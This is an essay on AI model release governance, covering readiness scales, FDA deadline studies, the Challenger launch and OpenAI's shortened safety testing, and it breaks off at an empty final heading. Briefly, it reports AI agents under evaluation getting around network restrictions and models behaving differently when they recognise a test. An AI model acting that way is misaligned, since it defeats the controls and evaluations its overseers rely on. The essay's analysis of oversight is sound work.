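# Separating technical readiness from governance readiness in AI model release decisions

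## Technical readiness and governance readiness

A release decision, in which a developer decides whether to give people access to an AI model, requires two separate judgements. Technical readiness means that the model performs its intended tasks well enough and that the systems that serve it work. Governance readiness means that the developer has the evidence, safeguards, independent review and accountable decision-maker it needs to authorise the release. A model can work well for months before anyone can authorise its release, and the engineers who can confirm that it works may not be the people with the authority to release it.

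The gap matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, because improving a model can make its release harder to justify. The skill that lets a model repair one company's software also lets it break into another company's network. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from the same biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities that it tracks as possible routes to severe harm.

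Neither "technical readiness" nor "governance readiness" has a standard meaning. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (2026), dos Santos and Mosconi apply "governance readiness" to organisations that use AI. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, apply it to military programmes. An appendix to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) paraphrases other readiness scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialisation, machine learning and human operators. Calling a model "ready" therefore conveys very little without stating what it is ready for and who made that judgement.

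### Running a test and judging its result

Building safety tests, running them and estimating the error in their results are technical work. Deciding whether those results justify a release is a governance judgement, and more testing does not make it a technical one. Browne and Bailey give the example of a military system with a 5% error rate in ideal conditions and perhaps a higher one in unusual cases. The same error rates may be tolerable if the system offers recommendations but intolerable if it controls a lethal weapon.

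Established risk management already separates the two steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that risk analysis estimates a harm's likelihood and severity, while risk evaluation compares that estimate with preset criteria to determine whether the risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, a regulator, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier developers mostly use their own thresholds, and Ziosi et al. found that they apply them in quite different ways.

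OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates how much judgement remains after testing. The company treats the abilities a model shows in a one-off test as a lower bound on what it can do. Some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but a score at the preset level does not prove that it has. The finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. That was a decision about how to act under uncertainty, which test results could not determine.

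Fixing a pass mark in advance and obeying it would help a developer, but it mostly moves the judgement to an earlier date, when somebody chooses the mark. Somebody must also decide whether to believe the score. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can change its behaviour, so a clean result may describe how the model behaves in tests better than how it behaves in use.

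### The four combinations

Because either kind of readiness can arrive without the other, a model can be in any of four positions.

- Ready on both counts. An ordinary case would be a small revision of a model already on sale: it runs on the existing servers, shows no new dangerous ability in testing, keeps its safeguards and has the approval of the person responsible.
- Technically ready, without governance readiness. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, but the company refused to release it, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported.
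- Ready for approval, but technically unready. Suppose a developer has reviewed and approved a modest translation model, and a load test then shows the servers dropping a third of all requests. The release waits for the engineers. If their repair changes the model or its safeguards, part of the review has to happen again.
- Ready on neither count. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it used smaller runs to study model behaviour and validate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). There was no finished model to serve, and the evidence that would have supported serving one did not exist either.

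Governance failures can be harder to notice than technical ones. Operators notice within minutes when a server drops requests, but a missing review can go unnoticed, particularly when someone has signed off without one. Dos Santos and Mosconi examined 1,757 AI deployments in the United States government's inventory, together with two databases of AI threats and incidents. Most of the deployments reported internal review approval, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards. Superficial approvals were associated with more deployment, and substantive safeguards with less. The direction of causation is uncertain, since agencies may reserve substantive safeguards for difficult systems that would have moved slowly anyway. Federal agencies are also not frontier developers. Still, the findings are a good reason not to accept a recorded approval as proof of governance readiness.

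### A model's path to release

During pre-training, a model acquires broad knowledge from a very large body of data. The developer then shapes its behaviour in post-training, for instance to fit human preferences. In its account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an intergovernmental reporting scheme, OpenAI describes risk assessment at every stage from pre-training to product policy.

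Training produces many versions of a model. The release candidate is the exact combination of model version, safeguards and settings that the developer submits for approval. The exact version matters because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI says that events such as further post-training, or a new integration that raises risk, could undermine its grounds for accepting a model's risks.

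The developer then evaluates how useful the candidate is and whether it reaches any capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that require stronger safeguards. A developer publishes these thresholds in its safety framework, which explains how it assesses and responds to severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

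Governance can begin well before a company has a release candidate to approve. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities. It then extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, while some of the model's training was still on hold. Help Net Security says the monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

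A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or harm of misuse or unwanted model behaviour, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output or limiting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer accounts for the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe a loop in which the developer reassesses this risk after every new mitigation and, if it is still too high, adds more mitigations, halts the deployment or recalls the model if it is already released.

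Reviewers deciding on a release may have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Or they may have a risk report, which is the developer's written account of the risks and its reasons for proceeding. The public usually gets a system card, which reports the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The decision owner is the named person who approves or refuses the release and is accountable for the decision. Stop authority is the power to halt a release or a running system, and many people who can advise against a release do not have it.

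Developers usually deploy a frontier model internally, for use by their own staff or systems, before deploying it externally to customers or the public. They can set a deployment gate between these stages, which the model may not pass until it has a recorded approval based on stated criteria. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) with a safety review before a model advances.

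Monitoring continues after release and can lead developers to reconsider the decision. When OpenAI records why it accepts a model's risks, it also records foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Browne and Bailey similarly point out that a system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later if retraining changes it or its performance drifts.

### Technology readiness levels

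The practice of grading readiness comes from spaceflight. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974. According to NASA, it had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. Industry and other parts of government adopted the nine-level version, usually abbreviated TRL, for "technology readiness level".

In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted readiness levels for machine learning. They added a level 0 for pure theory and a review at every level, by a panel that widens as the work moves from research towards a product. The table shows their levels beside those in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

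| Level | NASA | Lavin and colleagues | Review in the machine-learning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | First principles | Head of the research team |
| 1 | Basic principles | Goal-oriented research | Fellow researchers |
| 2 | Concept for an application | Proof of principle | Check of the earlier research claims |
| 3 | Proof of concept | System development | Applied AI and engineering staff join |
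| 4 | Component works in the laboratory | Proof of concept | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5 | Component works in a relevant environment | Machine-learning "capability" | Product requirements and stakeholder agreement |
| 6 | Prototype works on realistic problems | Application development | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 | Prototype works in its operational environment | Integration | Data pipelines, test suites and ethics |
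| 8 | Finished system is "flight qualified" | Flight-ready | All stakeholders; go or no-go |
| 9 | System has flown a successful mission | Deployment | Repeated at regular intervals |

NASA's readiness scale measures maturity and cannot also serve as permission to fly. The exit criterion for level 9, the top level, is documented results from a mission, so if a system needed level 9 before launch, nothing new could ever fly. Someone has to authorise the first flight of a system at level 8 or below, on grounds the scale does not provide. NASA's *NPR 7123.1D* treats the two subjects separately, with the readiness levels in one appendix and the entrance and success criteria for reviews in another. The readiness level is incomplete even as an engineering guide, since NASA pairs it with a second assessment of how hard further progress will be.

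The word "risk" also has a narrower sense in this tradition. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, treats a technology as ready when it is developed enough to go into a system without too much risk. The guide attributes delays and rising costs to immature technology, and both fall on the programme. A frontier developer must also weigh harm to people who never chose to use its model.

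The machine-learning version comes closer to governance. Lavin and colleagues require ethics considerations on the summary card that follows a project through the levels, and they make legal compliance a compulsory part of the level 6 review. They also expect projects to move back to earlier levels, which they call switchbacks. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. They treat a system as only as ready as its least ready part. At level 8 the panel reviews every technical and product requirement and decides whether and when to deploy.

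The level 8 review lacks a standard for how much harm to outsiders is acceptable and a named person who is accountable for the decision. These omissions matter less for the systems Lavin and colleagues had in mind, such as a tool that picks out abnormal brain tissue for an expert to inspect, because a team can list the tool's intended uses and check them. A general-purpose model has no such list, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating its misuse immature.

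Browne and Bailey try to close the gap by adding five criteria to the levels: alignment with the commanders' intent, justified confidence, data readiness, human readiness and governance. Under governance they want a risk management plan, independent audits or peer reviews, a fallback or "kill switch", and a way for operators to report problems. Adding these criteria can greatly change a system's rating. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying AI readiness automatically, cites case studies under a framework with the same five dimensions in which commercially mature systems, at level 9 on the old scale, scored as low as level 1. Browne and Bailey concede that formal governance can decay into box-checking. They also allow that an urgent need might justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided the shortfall is known, so someone must still decide whether to field it.

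### Readiness of the receiving organisation

"Governance readiness" has another sense, which concerns the body that will use a system after somebody else has built it. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, call this Institutional Alignment Readiness and assess it for one system in one institution at a time. It has five dimensions:

- institutional and operational compatibility, such as a documented approval route and a fit with daily work;
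- data ecosystem maturity, meaning lawful access to enough representative data;
- human oversight capacity, including qualified reviewers with the authority to override the system;
- fiscal sustainability after the pilot money ends;
- regulatory alignment readiness, which covers consent, privacy and a route for complaints.

The dimensions come from two projects in a large public education system. One estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, to help staff decide whom to refer for a check. Data collection and early model development took two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six more months, largely because the team had to negotiate approval and access site by site. The other project analyses children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulty. Before wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, protocols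 against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referrals.

Legara and colleagues sort shortfalls by consequence instead of combining the dimensions into a score. Doubt about whether data can legally be shared may block deployment, a shortage of trained operators may only limit it to a pilot, and some lesser shortfalls need only be tracked. This seems more useful to a reviewer than a single score, which could be high despite a fatal defect in one of the five dimensions.

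The evidence is thin, though, as they acknowledge. It comes from two cases in one country's schools and has not been replicated elsewhere. Two cases are not enough to support their claim that each dimension is independently necessary. One obstacle in the photograph project, a training set too narrow for the children it was meant to serve, could just as easily count as a technical fault.

They leave to future work "provider readiness", the ability of the team behind a system to maintain it, support audits and respond to incidents. This overlaps with governance readiness on the developer's side. The two sides also depend on each other. Dos Santos and Mosconi trace governance failures partly to vendor-built systems, where the buyer has limited control and limited access for evaluation. A school or ministry in that position may be unable to examine the system it is approving, even with a well-staffed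 review panel.

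## How a launch date distorts a release decision

Developers often choose a launch date before safety testing has finished, or even started, because customers want notice, marketing staff need time to prepare, and someone has to reserve computing capacity. A date chosen for these reasons has no bearing on whether the model is safe to release. It can still affect the decision, because it changes how much evidence reviewers get and how they interpret it.

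### How the pressure works

Safety testing comes late because testers need something close to the release candidate. When earlier work overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testing gets shorter. Suppose a developer plans to finish training on April 1, test for six weeks and launch in mid-May. If training finishes four weeks late and the developer keeps the launch date, the testers have two weeks, even though nobody decided that two weeks was enough.

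The last steps of a review are the most exposed to deadline pressure. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2003 survey of staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Staff worried about the end of the process, when the FDA consults outside advisers and rushes to settle the drug's label. The label carries the warnings and the instructions for safe use, so a hasty one can do harm even if the drug deserves approval. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are probably the safeguards and usage limits that the developer settles after seeing the model's test results.

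Testers who are short of time also have to cut back on tests. They will probably keep the automated tests, which run overnight, and drop or shrink the slow ones, such as having biologists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. Something similar seems to have happened at the FDA. Carpenter and his co-authors found that after Congress introduced review deadlines, drugs were significantly less likely to be reviewed by a committee of outside experts before approval. Drugs the agency approved just before a deadline also seemed less likely to get such a review than other drugs, but that result was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

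A launch date can also reverse the burden of proof. Without one, a reviewer who finds the evidence of safety thin can wait for more. Once a date is set, the developer no longer has to show that the model is safe, and the reviewer needs a definite sign of danger to justify a delay. This matters most when test results are ambiguous, which is more likely when testing has been shortened.

Carpenter and colleagues also point out that everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes quickly, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, add that a regulator gets little credit for rejecting a dangerous drug, since nobody sees the harm it would have done. An AI developer is in much the same position. Its customers and competitors notice a late launch at once,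 but the effects of a rushed test may surface months later, and people may never trace them back to the test.

Finally, each shortcut makes the next one easier. If a team skips a repeat test and the release goes well, skipping it again looks reasonable, even though one smooth release is weak evidence that the test is unnecessary. If the test would have caught a serious problem in one release out of 20, a developer could skip it for ten releases in a row and still have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. By then the shorter procedure is the company's normal practice, and anyone who asks for the old one appears to be asking for something extra.

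### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best measurements of deadline pressure come from drug regulation, where researchers can compare hundreds of decisions and their outcomes. The FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs in the two decades before 1992. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies and in return set review targets of six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months (later 10) for the rest. The agency had to meet these targets for 90% of drugs, and tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on it.

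In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported. The FDA immediately objected. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

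Carpenter then admitted mistakes in the data and published a revised analysis, but stood by the conclusion. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, against 5% of the 226 others. The odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a severe problem (the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one), is a little over 3. But these percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a handful from one group to the other would noticeably change the result. The two sides also apparently sorted drugs differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

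In their 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues first examined timing, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, this rate was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the law there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and it rose sharply in the tenth month once the deadline was 10. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

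They then followed 337 drugs approved after the law came in and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's label warning for serious adverse reactions, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These drugs also had more safety alerts. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to about 32.

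In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the pattern). After they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no association between review timing and later warnings or withdrawals. However, only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn, so the study had little chance of detecting anything but a large effect.

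In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is good evidence against the claim that the law made drugs in general much more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Carpenter's claim, which concerns only the drugs that the FDA approved as a deadline approached. Those drugs could be worse than average without changing the average much.

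Other datasets tend to support Carpenter. An analysis of 222 treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, summarised in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, found that near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. But treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, which critics of fast review should consider. Perhaps the quick reviews were the easy cases. Either way, a fast review seems to differ from one cut short to meet a date.

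Cohen, Gurun and Li studied deadlines that no law had set. Drug regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. They also approve more at the ends of months and in the week before local holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December.

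Cohen and colleagues also checked whether the December drugs were harder cases. These drugs were no more novel than the others, and there was no sign that companies had timed their applications to reach a tired reviewer. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, partly because popular drugs attract more of them, but controlling for market size in the American data did not change the result.

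Deadlines therefore almost certainly change when regulators approve drugs. They probably also make some approvals worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and the FDA's economists may be right that it is small. The pattern is particularly relevant to other fields because approvals piled up before the FDA's deadline even though reviewers could have met it with a refusal. Refusals may have piled up too, since neither team had data on their timing, but the option to refuse clearly did not keep reviewers from rushing approvals.

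### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint sealed with rubber O-rings had failed in one of its solid rocket boosters. Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its managers then reversed that advice, though its engineers still opposed the launch.

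The Rogers Commission, which investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the contractor Thiokol's original advice against launching, its engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of trouble with the O-rings. They also did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The commission considered it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Safety staff were in no position to tell them. The commission noted with some surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol the night before the launch, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one.

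A schedule that NASA could not keep lay behind this. After the shuttle's test flights ended in 1982, one early plan called for a mission every week. In 1985 NASA was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. The commission found that even the nine missions flown in 1985 had strained the system, because NASA had set the schedule without providing the resources to meet it. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the commission's statement that the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main way of reaching space "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". The House Committee on Science and Technology ran its own inquiry and accepted that Congress had contributed to the pressure.

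The sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more weight on what happened in the years before. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises her account of the "normalization of deviance", in which NASA gradually came to treat anomalies as normal, including the O-rings' behaviour in cold weather. Vaughan saw the same process in the foam strikes that preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Poor communication between the agency's layers, which she calls "structural secrecy", made this process worse.

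These explanations overlap, but they call for different remedies. A later launch date would not by itself have helped managers who never heard the engineers' objection. Passing the objection on would have helped less if its recipients already saw worn seals as routine. Since the evidence is one disaster, studied by people who knew how it ended, nobody can say exactly how much the schedule was to blame. The case does establish that a recommendation not to launch can be reversed overnight without the engineers behind it changing their minds.

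### OpenAI's testing in 2024 and 2025

The clearest account of schedule pressure at a frontier developer concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The company had promised the White House the previous year that it would test new models rigorously, and this was its first big chance to use its new procedure for catastrophic risks. The *Washington Post* reported that July, in an article the Sun Journal republished, that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set, according to three people familiar with the matter. The company sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and the testers did the evaluations in a single week.

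OpenAI had anticipated the short testing period and prepared for it. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that the week was "squeezed" but long enough to finish them. The team did practice runs before the model arrived and had human evaluators standing by in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, it also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

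The fallback was sensible because it gave the reviewers something to recommend that wouldn't disappoint everyone. It also shows that the burden of proof was on demonstrating a risk, since OpenAI would launch something on the chosen date and only an alarming result would change what it launched. An unclear result, which a one-week test could easily produce, would apparently not have changed the plan. Meanwhile, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders on these risks, had been warned that it would have little time to study the results.

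The preparedness team's representative told the *Post* that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again'", and Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. In April 2025, however, the *Financial Times* reported that testing time had shrunk from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. Some OpenAI researchers said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness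 Framework.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that OpenAI also launched Deep Research, a tool that does online research for users, in February 2025, before publishing the tool's safety report.

These accounts are good evidence that a launch date put pressure on testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, though they rely mostly on anonymous people at one company. OpenAI did confirm the single week. The accounts do not establish that the tests missed anything. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of these reports links a harm to the shorter testing. The number of days is also not very informative on its own, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a minor revision needs less work than a new model. Schedules do not always determine release decisions either, since OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

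To repeat the drug studies for AI, a researcher would need the testing time for many releases and an agreed measure of what went wrong afterwards. Until someone has both, the size of the effect in AI is a guess. One reason to expect a larger effect than in drug regulation is that FDA reviewers work for a public agency that does not profit from the drug, whereas a developer's reviewers usually work for the company that wants to launch. On the other hand, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, which limits the harm from some mistakes, unless it has also published the model for anyone to download.

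### The cost of waiting

Delay also does harm, and people debating drug approval have taken this more seriously than people discussing AI safety sometimes do. Patients can die waiting for a good drug to be approved, just as they can die from taking a bad one, but the deaths caused by waiting are much harder to identify. The Mercatus Center argues that an overly strict FDA deprives patients of helpful treatments now and leads companies to develop fewer new ones later. A similar argument applies to an AI model that is good at finding security flaws. While its developer holds it back, defenders can't use it to repair their software, and attackers may get an equivalent model elsewhere.

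Deadlines can also speed up slow reviewers. KFF Health News reported that the FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, because the law that set them also introduced fees that paid for more staff. Tabarrok, in *An FDA Report Card*, describes wide variation in performance among 12 of the agency's review divisions, based on nearly 200 products. If some divisions take much longer than others over comparable work, part of the delay may not improve safety. An AI safety team with no time limit could also delay releases without making them safer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

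The researchers who found harm from FDA deadlines do not claim that the agency should abolish them. Carpenter and his co-authors allow that the deadlines' net benefits may still have been positive. Using several rough assumptions, Cohen, Gurun and Li estimate that rushed December reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe, but they could not measure how many patients the approved drugs helped. They write that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty review might bring the standard closer to where it should be.

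They also see the limit of that argument. An agency that is too cautious should relax its standard for every drug, not only for those it happens to reach in late December. The same reasoning applies to a developer's tests. If they take too long for what they reveal, the developer can hire more testers, automate more of the work or drop a test from every release. Slow tests don't justify testing a model less because its training finished late.

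## Setting criteria, testing time and exceptions in advance

A developer can avoid much of this pressure by setting the rules for a release decision before it sees test results or commits to a launch date. It first writes the pass criteria, then freezes the release candidate and starts the testing period. It announces a launch date only after the decision owner approves the release. Without that approval, the developer does not release the model, and an approval expires when the evidence behind it goes out of date.

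### From criteria to expiry

A useful criterion specifies the test, the pass mark and what happens if the result is unclear. In a hypothetical example, expert testers might get ten days and 200 attempts to extract restricted biological advice from the model. Two successes or fewer would be a pass, six or more would be a failure, and three to five would lead to a longer test that the developer had also described in advance. Without that middle band, whoever argues hardest decides how to treat an unclear result, and close to a launch that person probably wants to launch.

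OpenAI already sets some criteria in advance. It sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand for its automated tests for dangerous capabilities, and for each safeguard its staff choose how to measure effectiveness and what level to reach. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare the practice to medicine, where researchers write down before a trial what will count as a pass. Without criteria set in advance, people tend to adjust the standard to fit the result.

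The developer then freezes the release candidate so that users get the version that was tested. The freeze should cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its filters, its standing instructions, the tools it can use and the list of who gets access. Under OpenAI's framework, an earlier report on a model's capabilities or safeguards may no longer apply if the developer later lets customers fine-tune the model, publishes its weights or adds significant features.

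OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. If this is a separate variant, the developer has to freeze it too and record how it differs from the release version. Urgent bug fixes will also come up during testing. Someone outside the launch team should decide which tests a fix invalidates, and the testers should then rerun them.

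The testing period starts at the freeze, so if training finishes four weeks late, the launch moves by four weeks and the testers lose no time. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which fills in the details of parts of the EU's AI Act, appears to suggest about 20 business days for evaluation, though a developer should confirm the number and its scope in the Code before building a schedule on it. Any such figure is best treated as a minimum, because laboratory studies with human participants can easily take longer.

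Approval also has to be an active step. If a report is missing, a reviewer is ill or a test is inconclusive, the model stays at its current stage, even if nobody has objected. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a similar default earlier in development, with structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The drawback is that reviewers can then block a release by doing nothing. To prevent this, the developer can require reviewers, by the deadline, to approve, refuse, or say what further evidence they need and how long it will take to get.

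Evidence about a model goes out of date when the model changes or when people find better ways to draw out abilities it already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes an earlier rule, in force from October 2024, that required a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains in training efficiency as well as computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

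An approval could have a similar expiry date, with earlier expiry after a major change or a serious incident. It should state what happens when it expires, since withdrawing a model that customers depend on is harder than delaying one they have never used. The developer might keep the model running for a fixed period while reviewers reassess it, without expanding access.

### Why the date should wait for approval

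Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes 20 business days, each round has a 40% chance of failing the candidate, and each failure adds 15 business days for repairs and another round. The chance of approval within *n* rounds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, so approval comes by day 20 in 60% of cases, by day 35 in 84% and by day 50 in 94%. On average it comes on day 30.

If a manager promises a launch on day 25, the five spare days don't make approval by that date more likely, because no result arrives between day 20 and day 35. A promise of day 34 would be no safer. In 40% of cases, the developer reaches the promised date without an approval and must either disappoint its customers or override its reviewers. If it plans five releases this way, it has about a 92% chance of facing this choice at least once.

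Promising day 50 instead cuts the risk to 6%, but an approved model then sits unused for six weeks in 60% of cases. Waiting for approval before announcing anything avoids both problems. Customers and the staff who reserve computing capacity still need notice, so the developer can give its planners a private range of dates and leave a week or two between approval and launch.

In practice, the chance of failure will vary between rounds. It should fall in later rounds if the repairs work, and rise if the problem is deep. A developer with records of its past rounds can replace the 40% with its own figure. If that figure is 5%, an early announcement does much less harm.

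### Rules for retesting

Repeated testing creates a different problem. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 20% of the time. If the developer can run the test three times and keep the best result, and the runs are independent, the model has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of passing. With five runs, the chance is 67%. This can happen without cheating if the team finds a plausible reason to distrust each failure but doesn't question the pass.

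Repetition helps if the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and counts them all. Suppose a safe model passes the same test 90% of the time. If a candidate must pass at least two runs out of three, the unsafe model gets through only about 10% of the time and the safe one 97% of the time, both better than with a single run. Real runs of the same test share questions and blind spots, so they are not fully independent, and the true figures in both illustrations will be less extreme.

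Several rules follow for a developer's test plan:

- Testers do not rerun a test on an unchanged candidate unless the plan already called for several runs. If it did, every run counts.
- A technical fault, such as a crashed server, can void a run. Whoever declares the fault should do so before seeing the score if possible, and the same fault must void a pass as readily as a failure.
- A repaired model is a new candidate with a new freeze. Testers repeat every test the repair could have affected, using questions the engineers haven't seen, because a repair aimed at known questions may improve the score without improving the model.
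- After a set number of failed rounds, perhaps three, the candidate goes back to development.
- The decision owner sees all the results, including voided runs.

The limit on rounds matters because repairs may not work. If the repairs in the first illustration do nothing, each extra 15 days only gives the model another try, and an unsafe model that fails on day 20 still has a fair chance of approval by day 50.

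### Time to build and time to check

A fixed testing period protects one release but doesn't show whether testing is keeping up with development across model generations. To track this, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for each generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review.

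They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before resolving the important questions about the last one, though they do not claim that checking must take less time than building. Each developer would therefore also publish a rule for what it must finish before its next major step. Their example of delay is the incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation got around network restrictions. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

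The proposal requires few resources, and a developer could adopt it without waiting for its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested and fairly easy to game. A company can start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it finishes on time. They want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks. Until one exists, they would have the developer publish its definitions and disclose that it is timing itself.

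Anthropic's recent delays show why publishing schedules in advance matters. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. However, publishing checking times also risks shortening them. If one developer reports 40 days and its rival reports 15, investors may well ask the first why it is so slow.

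### Fixed thresholds and judgement

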